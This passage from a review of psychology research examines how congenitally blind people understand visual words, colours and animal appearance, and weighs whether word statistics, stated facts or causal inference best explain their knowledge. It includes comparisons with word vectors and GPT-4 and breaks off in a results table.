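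Visual words also have figurative uses, as when someone sheds light on a problem. According to conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff helped to develop, people make sense of such expressions by treating understanding as a kind of seeing. On embodied versions of the theory, they do this by simulating the experience of sight, so people who have never seen should have trouble with them. Minervino, Martín and colleagues tested this in *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* (2018) with Spanish-speaking students in Argentina, 20 born blind and 20 sighted in each of two experiments. The students heard short expressions and chose the best of three interpretations, or said that the expression made no sense to them.

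For familiar visual metaphors, such as "clear book", blind students chose the best answer 84% of the time and sighted students 86%. But people may have learned "easy to understand" as a second meaning of "clear". The second experiment therefore used expressions that hardly ever appeared in a Google search, and the blind students scored 72% and the sighted students 71%. The blind students were seven or eight years older on average, which may have helped them. The test also requires less visual knowledge than it seems to. Someone can understand a new phrase such as "a photoshopped version of reality" by knowing that photoshopping makes a picture misleading, without knowing what a retouched photograph looks like.

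### Could other senses be doing the work?

All these results are also compatible with remapping. Sounds vary in intensity and periodicity, the same two dimensions that Bedny and colleagues found for light. A stare lasts longer than a peek, just as exploring something thoroughly by hand takes longer than touching it quickly. If blind people draw on such parallels, their ratings would look ordinary even though their concepts still depended on senses other than sight. Minervino and colleagues raise a similar possibility for metaphors. A blind person might understand the metaphor of a cloud obscuring someone's ideas by imagining a cloth between a person and an object within reach.

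The ratings separate looking verbs from touch verbs, but this does not rule out a role for touch. Blind people may know that peeking involves the eyes and still use their experience of brief touches to judge how it differs from staring.

Dutriaux and Bottini tested for remapping by interfering with movement. In earlier research, sighted people who held their hands behind their back while learning phrases remembered those about manual actions less well, but remembered those about seeing just as well. The posture probably inhibits the simulated action and so weakens the memory. If blind people understand seeing as exploring with the hands, the same posture should make "to see a guitar" harder for them to remember.

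The 25 early blind and 25 sighted participants, all blindfolded, listened to eight lists of phrases in Italian. Each list paired objects with three verbs of manual action ("to take"), three of vision ("to see") and three others, such as "to hear" or "to lose". Participants kept their hands on the table for four lists and behind their backs for the other four. They then compared the pitch of tones for about a minute, which stopped them from repeating the last few phrases to themselves. Finally, with their hands on the table, they heard each verb and tried to recall the object paired with it.

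The next table gives the odds of recalling an object learned with the hands in front, divided by the odds for one learned with the hands behind the back. A value above 1 means people remembered more of the objects they learned with their hands in front.

| Phrases | Early blind | Sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Action ("to take a guitar") | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Vision ("to see a guitar") | 0.53 | 1.37 (not significant) |
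| Control ("to hear a guitar") | 1.00 (not significant) | 1.26 (not significant) |

Holding the hands behind the back impaired memory for action phrases in both groups, as expected. For vision phrases, posture had a reliable effect only in the blind group, who remembered the phrases better with their hands behind their back, contrary to the prediction.

Dutriaux and Bottini offer two explanations. The first is that "see", "observe" and "admire" all evoke much the same hand movements in blind people, so phrases with these verbs are easy to confuse. The posture would suppress the movements and make the phrases more distinct. This would also help explain why the blind participants had no reliable advantage for vision phrases, although they remembered action and control phrases better than sighted people did. The second is that blind people take vision phrases to be about a sighted person, and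 so have to suppress their own hand-based interpretation, which may be easier with their hands out of the way.

Both explanations are reasonable, but Dutriaux and Bottini proposed them after seeing the result. If better and worse memory would both have counted as evidence of remapping, the experiment was a weaker test than its design suggests. As evidence of a common cause, they report that the more the posture impaired blind participants' memory for action phrases, the more it tended to improve their memory for vision phrases (correlation −0.34, p = 0.047). With 25 people, however, that p value fits only a one-tailed test, which counts evidence in one direction alone. A two-tailed test would give about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correlation also did not differ significantly from the one in the sighted group.

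The difference between the groups in how posture affected vision phrases is better supported (p = 0.003). It is reasonable evidence that "see" has some connection with the hands for people who lost their sight early, as Kelli's behaviour would suggest. But the task measured memory for pairs of words, so it doesn't show that blind people need this connection to understand "see". The first explanation is even a problem for remapping as a general account of visual verbs. If verbs of seeing all evoke similar hand movements, blind people would need some other knowledge to distinguish "peek" from "stare", whether from hearing, from their sense of time or from what people say.

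### Knowing about seeing or knowing about words

It is also possible that blind people rely on no sense at all when they rate visual verbs, and simply remember which words appear together in other people's speech. Bedny and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence against this. Similarity ratings are linked to other conceptual tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird. Blind people also use and define visual words sensibly, and they use the same brain regions as sighted people when they draw inferences from sentences about seeing.

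The link with other tasks is not very strong evidence here. It comes largely from familiar nouns, and a person with a good memory for how words are used might do well both at those tasks and at the ratings. Definitions are better evidence, though some people may be repeating explanations they have heard. Kelli's behaviour is harder to explain by word patterns alone. When asked to let her mother see the back of her trousers, she turned her body so that her mother could see it, rather than producing a word, and to do that she had to know something about where her mother was and what seeing requires. Computer models can help to test whether a sufficiently good learner could work out such things from word statistics.

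Bedny and colleagues regard the similarity of single words as a partial measure. A person who hears that Abigail glanced at Leo's face across a room might be asked whether Abigail now knows his eye colour, or whether he was wearing a hat. To answer, the person must understand more about sight than that a glance is short. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, Musz, Silverman and Bedny asked 18 people born blind and 18 sighted people questions like these. The participants heard about observers who saw or heard someone from nearby or far away, briefly or for longer. They judged how likely each observer was to know things such as the person's age, gender, or hair and eye colour.

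Both groups judged that hair colour is easier to see than eye colour, and that observers learn more when they are closer and when they look for longer. But the blind participants' judgments about vision varied more from person to person. They also gave more weight to how long the observer looked, while sighted people gave more weight to distance. Musz and colleagues conclude that people can learn from conversation which conditions affect seeing, but learn how much each one matters from first-hand experience. Remapping could also contribute to the difference. Blind people know from touch that examining something for longer reveals more, but an object within reach feels just as distinct when it is a little further away.

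## What people born blind know about colour and appearance, and where they differ

Touch can give blind people some idea of how a stare differs from a peek, but not of how red differs from orange. Blind adults still generally know which colours are alike, and they explain why things have colours much as sighted people do. They are less likely to know the colour of a particular animal or fruit, and those who do know it may not use it when grouping things.

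### Which colours are alike

Blind children start learning about colour early. According to Kim and colleagues, Kelli, the blind girl in Landau and Gleitman's studies, knew at four that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. She also knew that physical things have colours while mental things do not, and that people can perceive colour only with their eyes.

In 1978 Gloria Marmor, a researcher at Princeton, tested whether blind adults know how colours relate to one another. She gave participants 36 cards, each with a pair of colour words such as "green" and "gold", and asked them to rank the pairs by similarity. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* calls this one of the best early studies of the subject. Nine colours make 36 pairs, and a researcher can use a full set of rankings to map the colours by multidimensional scaling. Sighted people's rankings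 produce a ring, the colour wheel, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to purple and back to red. A person who knew only that red and orange are warm and blue and green are cool would produce two clumps instead of a ring.

*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, concludes that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. Reviewers disagree about how closely this knowledge matches that of sighted people. Mamus and colleagues list Marmor's study among those that found no difference, and a 1992 study by Shepard and Cooper among those that found one. Speed and colleagues cite both studies as evidence of striking similarity. Both descriptions could be fair, since blind and sighted people can agree on the broad arrangement of colours and differ in the details.

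Blind people also vary a good deal. In a 2018 study by Saysani, Corballis and Corballis, some blind participants reproduced the colour wheel and others departed far from it. If people depart from the wheel in different directions, their errors cancel out in the average, and the group's map can still look like a wheel. A person can therefore learn the wheel without sight, though not every blind person does. Those who do may also store it differently from sighted people. Ostarek and Bottini describe brain imaging in which colour similarity was represented in the visual cortex of sighted people but in language-related regions in blind people.

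People also associate colours with other qualities. In 2021 Saysani and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and slow to fast, and the two groups gave similar answers. A blind person cannot see that very hot things glow red or that unripe fruit is often green, but can hear people mention both. The source of some other associations is less clear. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early blind people judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. People seem to pick up part of this association without seeing colours, and sight may strengthen it.

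### What animals look like

Someone can know how colours relate to one another without knowing what colour a beaver is. Kim and colleagues tested knowledge of animals' appearance in 20 blind adults and two sighted groups, 20 people in the laboratory and 35 online. Participants read the names of animals on cards, in Braille or in print, and put the cards in order or sorted them into piles.

Blind and sighted participants ordered 13 animals by size and 15 by height, and the two groups' average orders were nearly identical. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, as did 19 of the 20 sighted participants. But individual blind participants matched the online group's order much less closely than individual sighted participants did. Average agreement for size was 50% among blind participants and 81% among sighted participants, and for height it was 30% and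 62%. Both groups put elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants consistently put bears above cows, or giraffes above elephants in height.

Participants also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They sorted animals by habitat and diet too, and household objects by where people keep them. For every pair of items, Kim and colleagues calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated these shares between groups. The table gives that correlation, followed by individuals' average agreement with the sighted group after Fisher's transformation.

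| Sorted by | Blind group against sighted group (rho) | Sighted individuals | Blind individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 (not significantly lower) |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Habitat | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.53 (not significantly lower) |
| Diet | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Where people keep objects | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 (not significantly lower) |

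Blind and sighted participants differed most clearly on colour. Sighted participants consistently sorted the animals into colour piles, such as a white one with polar bears, sheep and swans and a pink one with pigs and flamingos. The blind group's sorting showed no such piles. Blind participants also hardly agreed with one another about colour (0.18), so they did not share a different set of beliefs about which animals match. More than 30% of them gave answers about size, height, shape and texture that were indistinguishable from those of sighted people, but none did for colour.

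Two other tasks show the limits of blind people's knowledge of shape and texture. In one, participants picked the animal whose shape differed most from the other two. Blind participants chose the same animal as most of the online group 55% of the time, compared with 74% for sighted participants and 33% expected from guessing. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65% of sighted participants picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. But 63% of blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird.

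In the other task, participants said whether an animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur. Nearly everyone knew that pigeons have feathers, but 30% of the blind participants said that elephants have fur, and half said that hippos do. These are reasonable guesses for someone who knows that both animals are mammals. Guessing this way can even help, as with sharks, which have scales too fine to see easily. Most sighted people said that sharks have skin, while 55% of blind participants correctly said scales. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from its kind, a proposal that the next section examines.

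Some of the disagreement probably has little to do with appearance. Blind participants rated the animals as less familiar than sighted participants did, at an average of 2.6 compared with 3.3 on a four-point scale. They also agreed less with the sighted group about diet, which people can learn about without sight, and the table shows a larger gap for diet than for shape. Blind people may know less about animals in general, perhaps because they get less from zoos, picture books and wildlife films. This could hardly explain the result for colour, where the gap is about twice as large as for diet.

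### What colour things are, and why

Blind people handle fruit and household objects and hear about them every day, so these might seem a fairer test than hippos. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults for the usual colours of 54 things. These were natural things (like lemons), artifacts whose colour serves a purpose (like stop signs), and artifacts that could be almost any colour (like cars). Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with practically all of the sighted.

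The researchers measured how far a group agreed about an object's colour by calculating the chance that two colour words drawn at random from the group's answers would be the same. If all 20 people say "yellow", the chance is 1. If ten say "yellow" and the other ten all give different answers, it is 0.24. The blind group agreed much less than the sighted group, and the difference was about as large for natural things as for both types of artifact. Some colour facts do become common knowledge among blind people, though. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues point out in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that most blind people agree that school buses are yellow.

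Kim, Aheimer and colleagues then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two things of the same kind, picked at random, were to have the same colour. Both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match and that two books probably would not. Someone can know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour while being wrong about what that colour is.

As a control, participants also rated how likely two people were to use the object in the same way. This time the pattern reversed, and both groups rated artifacts higher than natural things, so they were not just assuming that natural things are more uniform in every respect.

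Blind people could still have answered by recalling remarks about strawberries and books. To prevent this, the researchers invented a remote island whose people used objects unknown to anyone else. Participants heard, for example, about a green gem called an Enly, which the islanders used for power, and a yellow Kanpa, which sprayed odourless chemicals in the home. They judged how likely the next object of each kind was to have the same colour. Both groups again expected more consistent colours from natural things, and from artifacts whose colour mattered to their function, than from other artifacts. Because the participants had never heard of these objects before, they must have applied a general understanding of how natural and manufactured things get their colours, which psychologists call an intuitive theory.

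Blind and sighted people's inferences about real objects differed slightly, although an early report of this work, *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color* (Kim, Yazzolino and colleagues, 2019), describes the two groups' inferences as identical. In log-odds, the units of the statistical model, the gap between natural things and artifacts such as cars was 4.3 for sighted people and 3.3 for blind people, a reliable difference. For the invented objects, the gap was about 2.4 in both groups. Sighted people may be more certain that strawberries match in colour because they have seen so many. Neither group had memories of the invented objects, which may explain why the two groups did not differ there.

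In the final part of the study, participants explained things such as why carrots are orange. Coders sorted the answers into types without knowing which group each came from. For natural things, about a third of each group said that it just is that way, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis turning plants green. For artifacts such as stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. For artifacts that could be any colour, both groups most often mentioned aesthetic choice (64% in one group and 44% in the other).

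The blind participants in this study often lacked arbitrary facts about colour but had much of the deeper understanding. Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that many people since Locke have instead supposed that a blind person could learn arbitrary facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would lack a deeper understanding.

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind people and two sighted groups, of 19 and 40, how many colours 60 artifacts were likely to have. The artifacts came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job but not the other, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. Both blind and sighted people gave more colours to the objects that many colours would help, and the size of this effect did not differ between them. Asked about fairy tale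 books, one blind participant explained that they are for children and colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

Sight still made some difference. Individual blind people's estimates correlated with those of the larger sighted group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for sighted people. For the differences within pairs, the correlations between group averages were 0.51 for blind people and 0.86 for sighted people. But blind participants agreed with one another almost as much as sighted participants did (Kendall's W was 0.54 and 0.57), whereas in the study of animals they had hardly agreed about colour at all. Knowing what a fairy tale book is for gives people a shared basis for working out how colourful it is, but little that people know about pigs and flamingos would lead them to conclude that both are pink.

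### What people use when nobody mentions colour

All these tasks draw attention to colour by asking about it. To see whether people use colour unprompted, Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill in 2007 had blind and sighted people judge which everyday things were alike. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the two groups' judgments correlated at more than 0.88, but blind people were less likely to take colour into account. Sighted people sorted fruits and vegetables partly by colour, and blind people did not.

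Speed and colleagues note that most of the blind participants scored highly when asked to name the colours of the fruits and vegetables, and those who knew that bananas are yellow still did not use colour in their judgments. Ignorance of the colours therefore does not explain the result. It is not clear why these participants knew so many colours when only half of those in the later study called bananas yellow. Blind people's knowledge of object colours may vary a good deal between small samples.

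People also reveal what they find important when they describe things in their own words. *BLIND* (2013) collects blind and sighted Italians' descriptions of 50 nouns and 20 verbs. Mamus and colleagues report that, compared with sighted people, blind people mentioned fewer perceptual features of concrete things, such as a pencil's cylindrical shape, and more features of the setting, such as paper.

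Mamus and colleagues tested whether the same was true of 60 Turkish speakers, 30 blind from birth or early childhood and 30 sighted. Eighteen of the blind participants could perceive some light. The researchers predicted that blind people would list fewer perceptual features in general, but this was true only for animals. Blind participants mentioned visual features such as colour about two-thirds as often as sighted participants. They mentioned some other features, including the shape of objects, the texture of things they could handle and the sounds of animals, about 1.2 times as often as sighted participants. Sighted people often named a specific colour, for example by calling a lion yellow, while blind people said only that something was colourful.

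The same people also had six seconds to convey each word by gesture alone, for a viewer who would later guess it. A blind person's odds of producing any gesture were about 20% of a sighted person's odds for animals, and about 30% for things too large to handle, such as a bridge. The difference was not significant for objects that people handle, such as a spoon. Time pressure probably does not explain the gap, because a second attempt with no time limit did not help blind participants more than sighted ones.

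Blind participants also gestured differently. They traced an object's outline in the air about a quarter as often as sighted participants, and they imitated an animal's movements less often. For "spoon", sighted people tended to mime eating, while blind people more often cupped a hand to show the spoon's hollow. For "bread", one sighted participant mimed cutting a loaf and one blind participant mimed smelling it.

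Blind participants mentioned the shapes of large objects more often than sighted participants did, but drew them less often in gesture. Mamus and colleagues suggest that knowing from language that something is round or tall differs from knowing its contours well enough to trace them. That would be a difference in knowledge that a test limited to words could easily miss. But blind people have never watched anyone gesture, so some of them may know a shape and lack practice in showing it. Blind participants said afterwards that they found animals hard because they did not know how some of them moved.

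Speed and colleagues asked 17 early blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience 100 things through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body. The two groups' ratings for sight did not differ significantly, averaging 4.1 for blind people and 4.4 for sighted people. Blind people gave higher ratings for touch, averaging 3.4 compared with 2.7. The researchers call this haptic compensation, meaning that touch takes over some of the role that sight has for other people. The higher touch ratings appeared for food, musical instruments, fabrics and even things known mainly by smell, but not for animals. Only two of the 20 animals were common pets, so few participants would have touched many of the others.

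Blind and sighted people gave similar ratings for sight on average, but they disagreed about some particular things. Blind people rated satin and kerosene as more visual than sighted people did, and perfume and deodorant as less so, perhaps because they know little about the design of the bottles. The two groups' ratings correlated at only 0.55 for sight, compared with 0.93 for touch and 0.94 for smell. Random variation among raters does not explain the low correlation for sight, since a rough calculation from the published reliability figures suggests that ratings this consistent could have correlated at up to about 0.90. Blind people evidently know that sight is important to most people's experience of things, but are less sure which things people know mainly by looking.

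Since the question was about "people", blind participants seem to have answered for the sighted majority when rating sight. But their ratings for touch differed from those of sighted people, apparently because their own reliance on touch influenced what they believed about everyone.

### Different concepts or different habits?

The low agreement about animal colours arises mostly because blind participants didn't know the colours, since they could not sort animals by colour even when asked to. Connolly and colleagues' result is more puzzling, because their participants knew the colours but did not use them. Researchers disagree about whether such people have a different concept of a banana or the same concept and different habits.

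Blind and sighted people may have different concepts because sorting and comparing are among the main uses of concepts. If yellowness makes a banana more like a lemon for one person but not for another, their concepts relate bananas to other things differently. Mamus and colleagues take this view, arguing that some visual features are not salient in blind people's concepts and that people use knowledge differently when they have acquired it only through language.

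The case for different habits starts from the fact that colour is far more useful to people who can see it. Ostarek and Bottini's example of the ripe banana suggests why. A blind shopper has to squeeze or smell a banana to judge its ripeness, so knowing that it is yellow is of little use. People with the same senses also differ in this way. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that Itzaj Maya people know more about plants and animals than undergraduates in Michigan, and that expertise affects how far people rely on biological categories when reasoning about living things. If a gardener and a cook sorted the same vegetables differently, few people would conclude that one of them lacked the ordinary concept of a carrot.

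Researchers could test the second view by asking blind people who know the colours of fruits to sort them by colour. If they did this as quickly and accurately as sighted people, the knowledge would be readily available and only the habit would be missing. If they were slow or made many mistakes, the colour would be more like an isolated fact that they can recite but not easily use. Clothes would be another good test. *Consensus Paper* gives the example of a blind person trying to match a shirt to trousers, where colour matters whether or not one can see it. If blind people group clothes but not fruit by colour, their priorities explain the difference better than a general inability to use what they know about colour.

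Someone who favours an embodied account could reply that the habit itself comes from the body, since sighted people use colour so readily only because they see it whenever they look at a banana. This is probably true, but it supports only a modest version of the account. If seeing makes colour convenient to use, blind and sighted people will sort fruit differently even if both store the fact that bananas are yellow in the same abstract form. To support the stronger claim that concepts consist partly of visual experience, researchers would have to find something about colour that blind people cannot work out even when they know the relevant facts and have a reason to use them. The reasoning about invented islands was a fair test of this, and blind people did as well on it as sighted people.

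## Whether visual knowledge comes from word statistics or from causal inference

The blind adults who guessed that hippos have fur probably inferred it from the kind of animal a hippo is, since it is unlikely that anyone had told them. Blind people must learn much of what they know about appearance from language. They could do this in several ways, and psychologists have argued since 2019 over which matters most.

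### Three routes from language to appearance

The simplest way for a blind person to learn that flamingos are pink would be to hear someone say so. Hauptman and colleagues argue that blind people must have been told that school buses are yellow, and indeed nothing about a school bus makes yellow more likely than orange. People can extend such facts a little. For example, someone who knows that Skittles come in many colours can guess that M&Ms do too. But stated facts don't help with things unlike any the listener has heard about, and remembering each fact separately takes a lot of memory.

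A learner might also pick up a flamingo's colour from word statistics, without anyone stating it. "Flamingo" may occur near words such as "lagoon" and "pink", and in similar contexts to "swan" and "pelican". From these patterns, a learner could come to associate flamingos with pinkness and with feathers. This assumes that words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts, a hypothesis stated by Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013) in *Distributional Learning of Appearance*.

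The remaining route is inference. A listener who knows that flamingos are birds, and that birds have feathers, can conclude that flamingos have feathers. For artifacts, people can reason from what the object is for. A school bus carries children through traffic, so a bright colour shared by all school buses would help other drivers notice it. To reason like this, people need an intuitive theory of why things look as they do, and children seem to have one early. Hauptman and colleagues cite a study in which children preferred to explain a flower's colour by sun and rain, but a can's colour by what somebody wanted. Inference has limits too, since a listener can infer that flamingos have feathers and school buses are bright, but not that flamingos are pink or school buses are yellow.

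Each way of learning what things look like should lead to different mistakes. People who rely on stated facts should not know the ones nobody mentioned. People who rely on how often words occur together might think elephants are white, because "white elephant" is a common phrase. People who infer an animal's appearance from its kind should think hippos have fur, because most mammals do.

### How a word vector yields a judgment

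Researchers study word statistics with programs that turn each word into a list of numbers, called a vector. Such a program starts with arbitrary numbers, often 300 per word, and works through a very large collection of text. It uses each word's numbers to predict the words around it, and adjusts the numbers slightly after every poor prediction. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, even if they never occur together.

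To compare two words, researchers treat each word's list of numbers as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For lists a and b with two numbers each, it is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²)). Suppose "flamingo" is (4, 1), "feathers" is (3, 1) and "fur" is (1, 3). The cosine is then 13/13.04, or nearly 1, for flamingo and feathers, and 7/13.04, or about 0.54, for flamingo and fur. The method therefore gives the answer that flamingos have feathers rather than fur, without using the rule that birds have feathers.

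### The exchange of 2019

In their original study of animals, Kim, Elli and Bedny found that blind people knew less about animals' colours than about other aspects of their appearance. They argued that blind people therefore don't learn appearance mainly from descriptions. Sighted people find colours easier to put into words than shapes or textures, so blind people who relied on descriptions should know colours best.

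Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, that this dismissed language too quickly. They tested word vectors on versions of the participants' tasks. The similarities between the vectors correlated with people's judgments of which animals are alike in shape, skin texture and colour, and captured shape much better than colour, as blind people do. Using the vectors to choose between skin, scales, fur and feathers also gave the right answer well above chance. The vectors partly reproduced which animals are related to which, so blind people could have learned from patterns of words even the kinds from which they are supposed to infer appearance.

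Lewis and colleagues also tried verbs such as "twinkle" and "flare". The vectors' similarities correlated with blind people's ratings at 0.63 and with sighted people's at 0.59. The two groups' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.90, so these vectors contained only part of what people know.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* that they had always considered language important and doubted only that people use it by tracking which words appear in similar contexts. A listener who hears that "florbs" are a type of bird knows at once that they have feathers and wings. On every property, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the vectors. They agreed strongly about both shape and texture, whereas by Kim and colleagues' reading the vectors matched them only on shape. The vectors also assigned feathers to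 goldfish, a mistake that no participant made. Some of the words that Lewis and colleagues had used to test shape, such as "fins" and "wings", indicate what kind of animal something is. Kim and colleagues therefore suspect that the vectors did well on shape because text conveys kinds well.

The pattern of mistakes favours Kim and colleagues' account. Someone reasoning from an animal's kind could sensibly think an elephant has fur, but not that a goldfish has feathers. However, this is evidence against one simple program more than against word statistics in general. A better program might learn the difference between fish and birds from the same text, and nobody knows how closely such a program resembles the way people absorb patterns in speech.

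A third group questioned whether sighted people mention animals' colours. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the 30 animals in the original study. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one. Only 25% of all mentions of an animal's colour gave the typical one. People seldom say that an elephant is grey or that a ball is round. Blind people's confusion about animal colours is therefore what one would expect if they learn from descriptions, because the descriptions are inconsistent.

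This is a good answer to the original argument, which assumed that people often say what is easy to say. Kim, Elli and Bedny accept the count in their second reply, *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019), but draw a different lesson from it. Many of the misleading colours come from exceptions and names, such as black sheep, the Pink Panther and the Red Lion Hotel. A learner who only counted words would get these animals wrong. Blind participants were less consistent than sighted ones, but they still named the typical colour more often than the most common wrong one. They must have either learned the typical colours elsewhere or made allowances for what speakers meant. Someone who remarks that "this crow is white" has presumably noticed something unusual, and a listener who understands this learns that crows are generally not white.

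Ostarek and colleagues also objected that inference from kind is circular, since a blind person has to learn the kinds from language. This shows that inference can't be the only source of blind people's visual knowledge. But Kim and colleagues had already acknowledged that blind people may well learn the kinds through language, and a person who has learned that an animal is a bird can infer a dozen other things about it. Ostarek and colleagues conclude that describing and inferring are so intertwined that neither comes first. That seems right about how knowledge grows over a lifetime, but it leaves open which of them produces the answer to a particular question.

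### How blue comes to be cold

Counting the colour words beside an animal's name is a crude use of word statistics. The psychologist Gary Lupyan and his colleagues later looked for colour knowledge spread more widely through a text. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) reanalysed ratings collected by Saysani and colleagues, in which 12 blind and 20 sighted people placed nine colours on 17 scales such as cold to hot.

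To place "blue" on the scale from cold to hot, the researchers subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot", which gives an arrow pointing from cold to hot. The colour's position is the cosine of the angle between this arrow and the vector for "blue". If "hot" is (3, 1) and "cold" is (1, 3), the arrow is (2, −2). A "blue" vector of (1, 2) scores −0.32, on the cold side, and a "red" vector of (3, 2) scores 0.20, on the hot side.

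These scores predicted both groups' ratings. With vectors trained on American fiction, ratings rose by 0.68 standard deviations among sighted people and 0.46 among blind people for each standard deviation increase in the score. These figures fell only to 0.58 and 0.37 when the researchers controlled for how often people name a colour on hearing the adjective, so a few obvious pairs, such as "green" and "unripe", did not explain the result. Vectors trained on fiction predicted the ratings better than those trained on news and radio talk or on a far larger collection of web pages, perhaps because novels contain more expressions such as "turning green with envy".

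The scores predicted blind people's ratings less well than sighted people's, which is odd if blind people depend more on word statistics. One reason may be that blind people differed more from one another, which would make their ratings harder to predict with any common measure. When Van Paridon and Lupyan added 130 sighted students to the analysis in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, the figures were closer, at 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people.

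To find out where in the text the associations came from, the researchers deleted sentences and retrained the vectors. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives, such as "the fire was red hot", made no real difference. They then asked 100 students for words that fit both a colour and an adjective, such as "ice" for blue and cold. Deleting every sentence that contained any of these 242 linking words made the vectors much worse at predicting people's ratings. The amount of text lost can't fully explain this drop, because these deletions removed 31% of the text, while deleting sentences with words close in meaning to the adjectives removed 80% and did less damage.

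Van Paridon and Lupyan also recorded how each sentence changed the vectors during training. All of the thousand sentences that most affected where "blue" fell between hot and cold contained "blue", "cold" or "hot", but only a few contained more than one of these words. One of the most influential described cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine. This kind of learner can therefore connect "blue" with "cold" without ever encountering the two words together, because both appear near words such as "ice".

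The study shows that ordinary text contains such knowledge, but not that people get it from there. To test this link, Van Paridon and colleagues asked 100 sighted students how much they read. Students who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the ones derived from word vectors trained on fiction. The researchers suggest that students at one university may already share too much language and culture for extra reading to matter.

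Hauptman and colleagues, summarising Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan's 2025 paper *Learning about color from language*, report that modern language models readily give the same colours for objects as sighted people would. Smaller models sometimes make the mistake that Kim and colleagues had predicted for a learner who counts words. For example, they answer "green" for bananas, because people tend to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. Blind people do not seem to make this mistake. Since the size of the model evidently matters a great deal, the small models' failures are weak evidence about what information text contains.

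### Are blind people more sensitive to word statistics?

In *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024) examined whether word statistics affect how quickly people recognise words. They reanalysed an experiment in which 21 early blind and 21 sighted Italians heard 120 adjectives and 120 invented words, each twice, and pressed a key to say whether each was a real word. For every adjective, the researchers averaged its cosine similarity to its five closest neighbours among 20,000 common words. A high average means that several other words are very close in meaning to the adjective.

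Both groups recognised such words faster, and the effect was stronger in the blind group. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a rise of 0.1 in the average cosine made blind people about 3.6% faster and sighted people about 2.5% faster. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.047), and Anceresi and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis. The adjectives were a mixture of abstract, visual and other sensory words, and telling a real word from an invented one requires no knowledge of appearance. The result fits the idea that blind people pay closer attention to how words are used, but it does not show that they work out what a hippo looks like from word use.

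Anceresi and colleagues also argue more generally that learning statistics and drawing inferences may not be separate processes. People are more likely to extend a property from one thing to another when the two seem alike. If "crow" and "sparrow" both have vectors close to "bird", a learner could apply what it knows about sparrows to crows by similarity alone, without an explicit rule about birds. Word vectors can even complete analogies, such as Berlin is to Germany as Rome is to Italy. Kim and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, had similarly suggested that programs would learn appearance better if they made inferences, explicitly or implicitly. The two groups therefore disagree more about what an inference consists of than about whether people make inferences.

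Someone who inferred how a thing looks from similar things would have trouble when similar things look different for a reason. For example, a fairy tale book and an instruction manual are both books, so someone who judged only by overall likeness would expect them to be about equally colourful, while someone who considered what the colours are for would expect them to differ.

### Guessing how colourful things are

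Hauptman and colleagues used such pairs to study people's guesses about how many colours things have. The 19 blind and 59 sighted adults guessed before they knew what else the researchers would ask. Another 20 sighted people rated from 1 to 7 how much having many colours would help each object do its job. These ratings correlated strongly with the average guesses of both the sighted adults (0.84) and the blind adults (0.82).

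The groups also agreed about which colours to expect. Both named blue, red and green more often for objects such as fairy tale books, and black and white more often for objects such as manuals. Across the 13 most common colour words, the size of this shift correlated at 0.98 between the groups. One blind participant thought a manual would have a single colour to make it easy to find among other booklets.

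The researchers asked the same questions of a version of the language model GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. The table below compares its guesses with people's. The figures in the first two rows are average correlations for individual participants, and those in the other two are correlations between group averages.

| | Sighted | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, compared with the sighted reference group | 0.72 | 0.59 |
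| Guesses, compared with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Differences within pairs, compared with sighted people | 0.86 | 0.51 |
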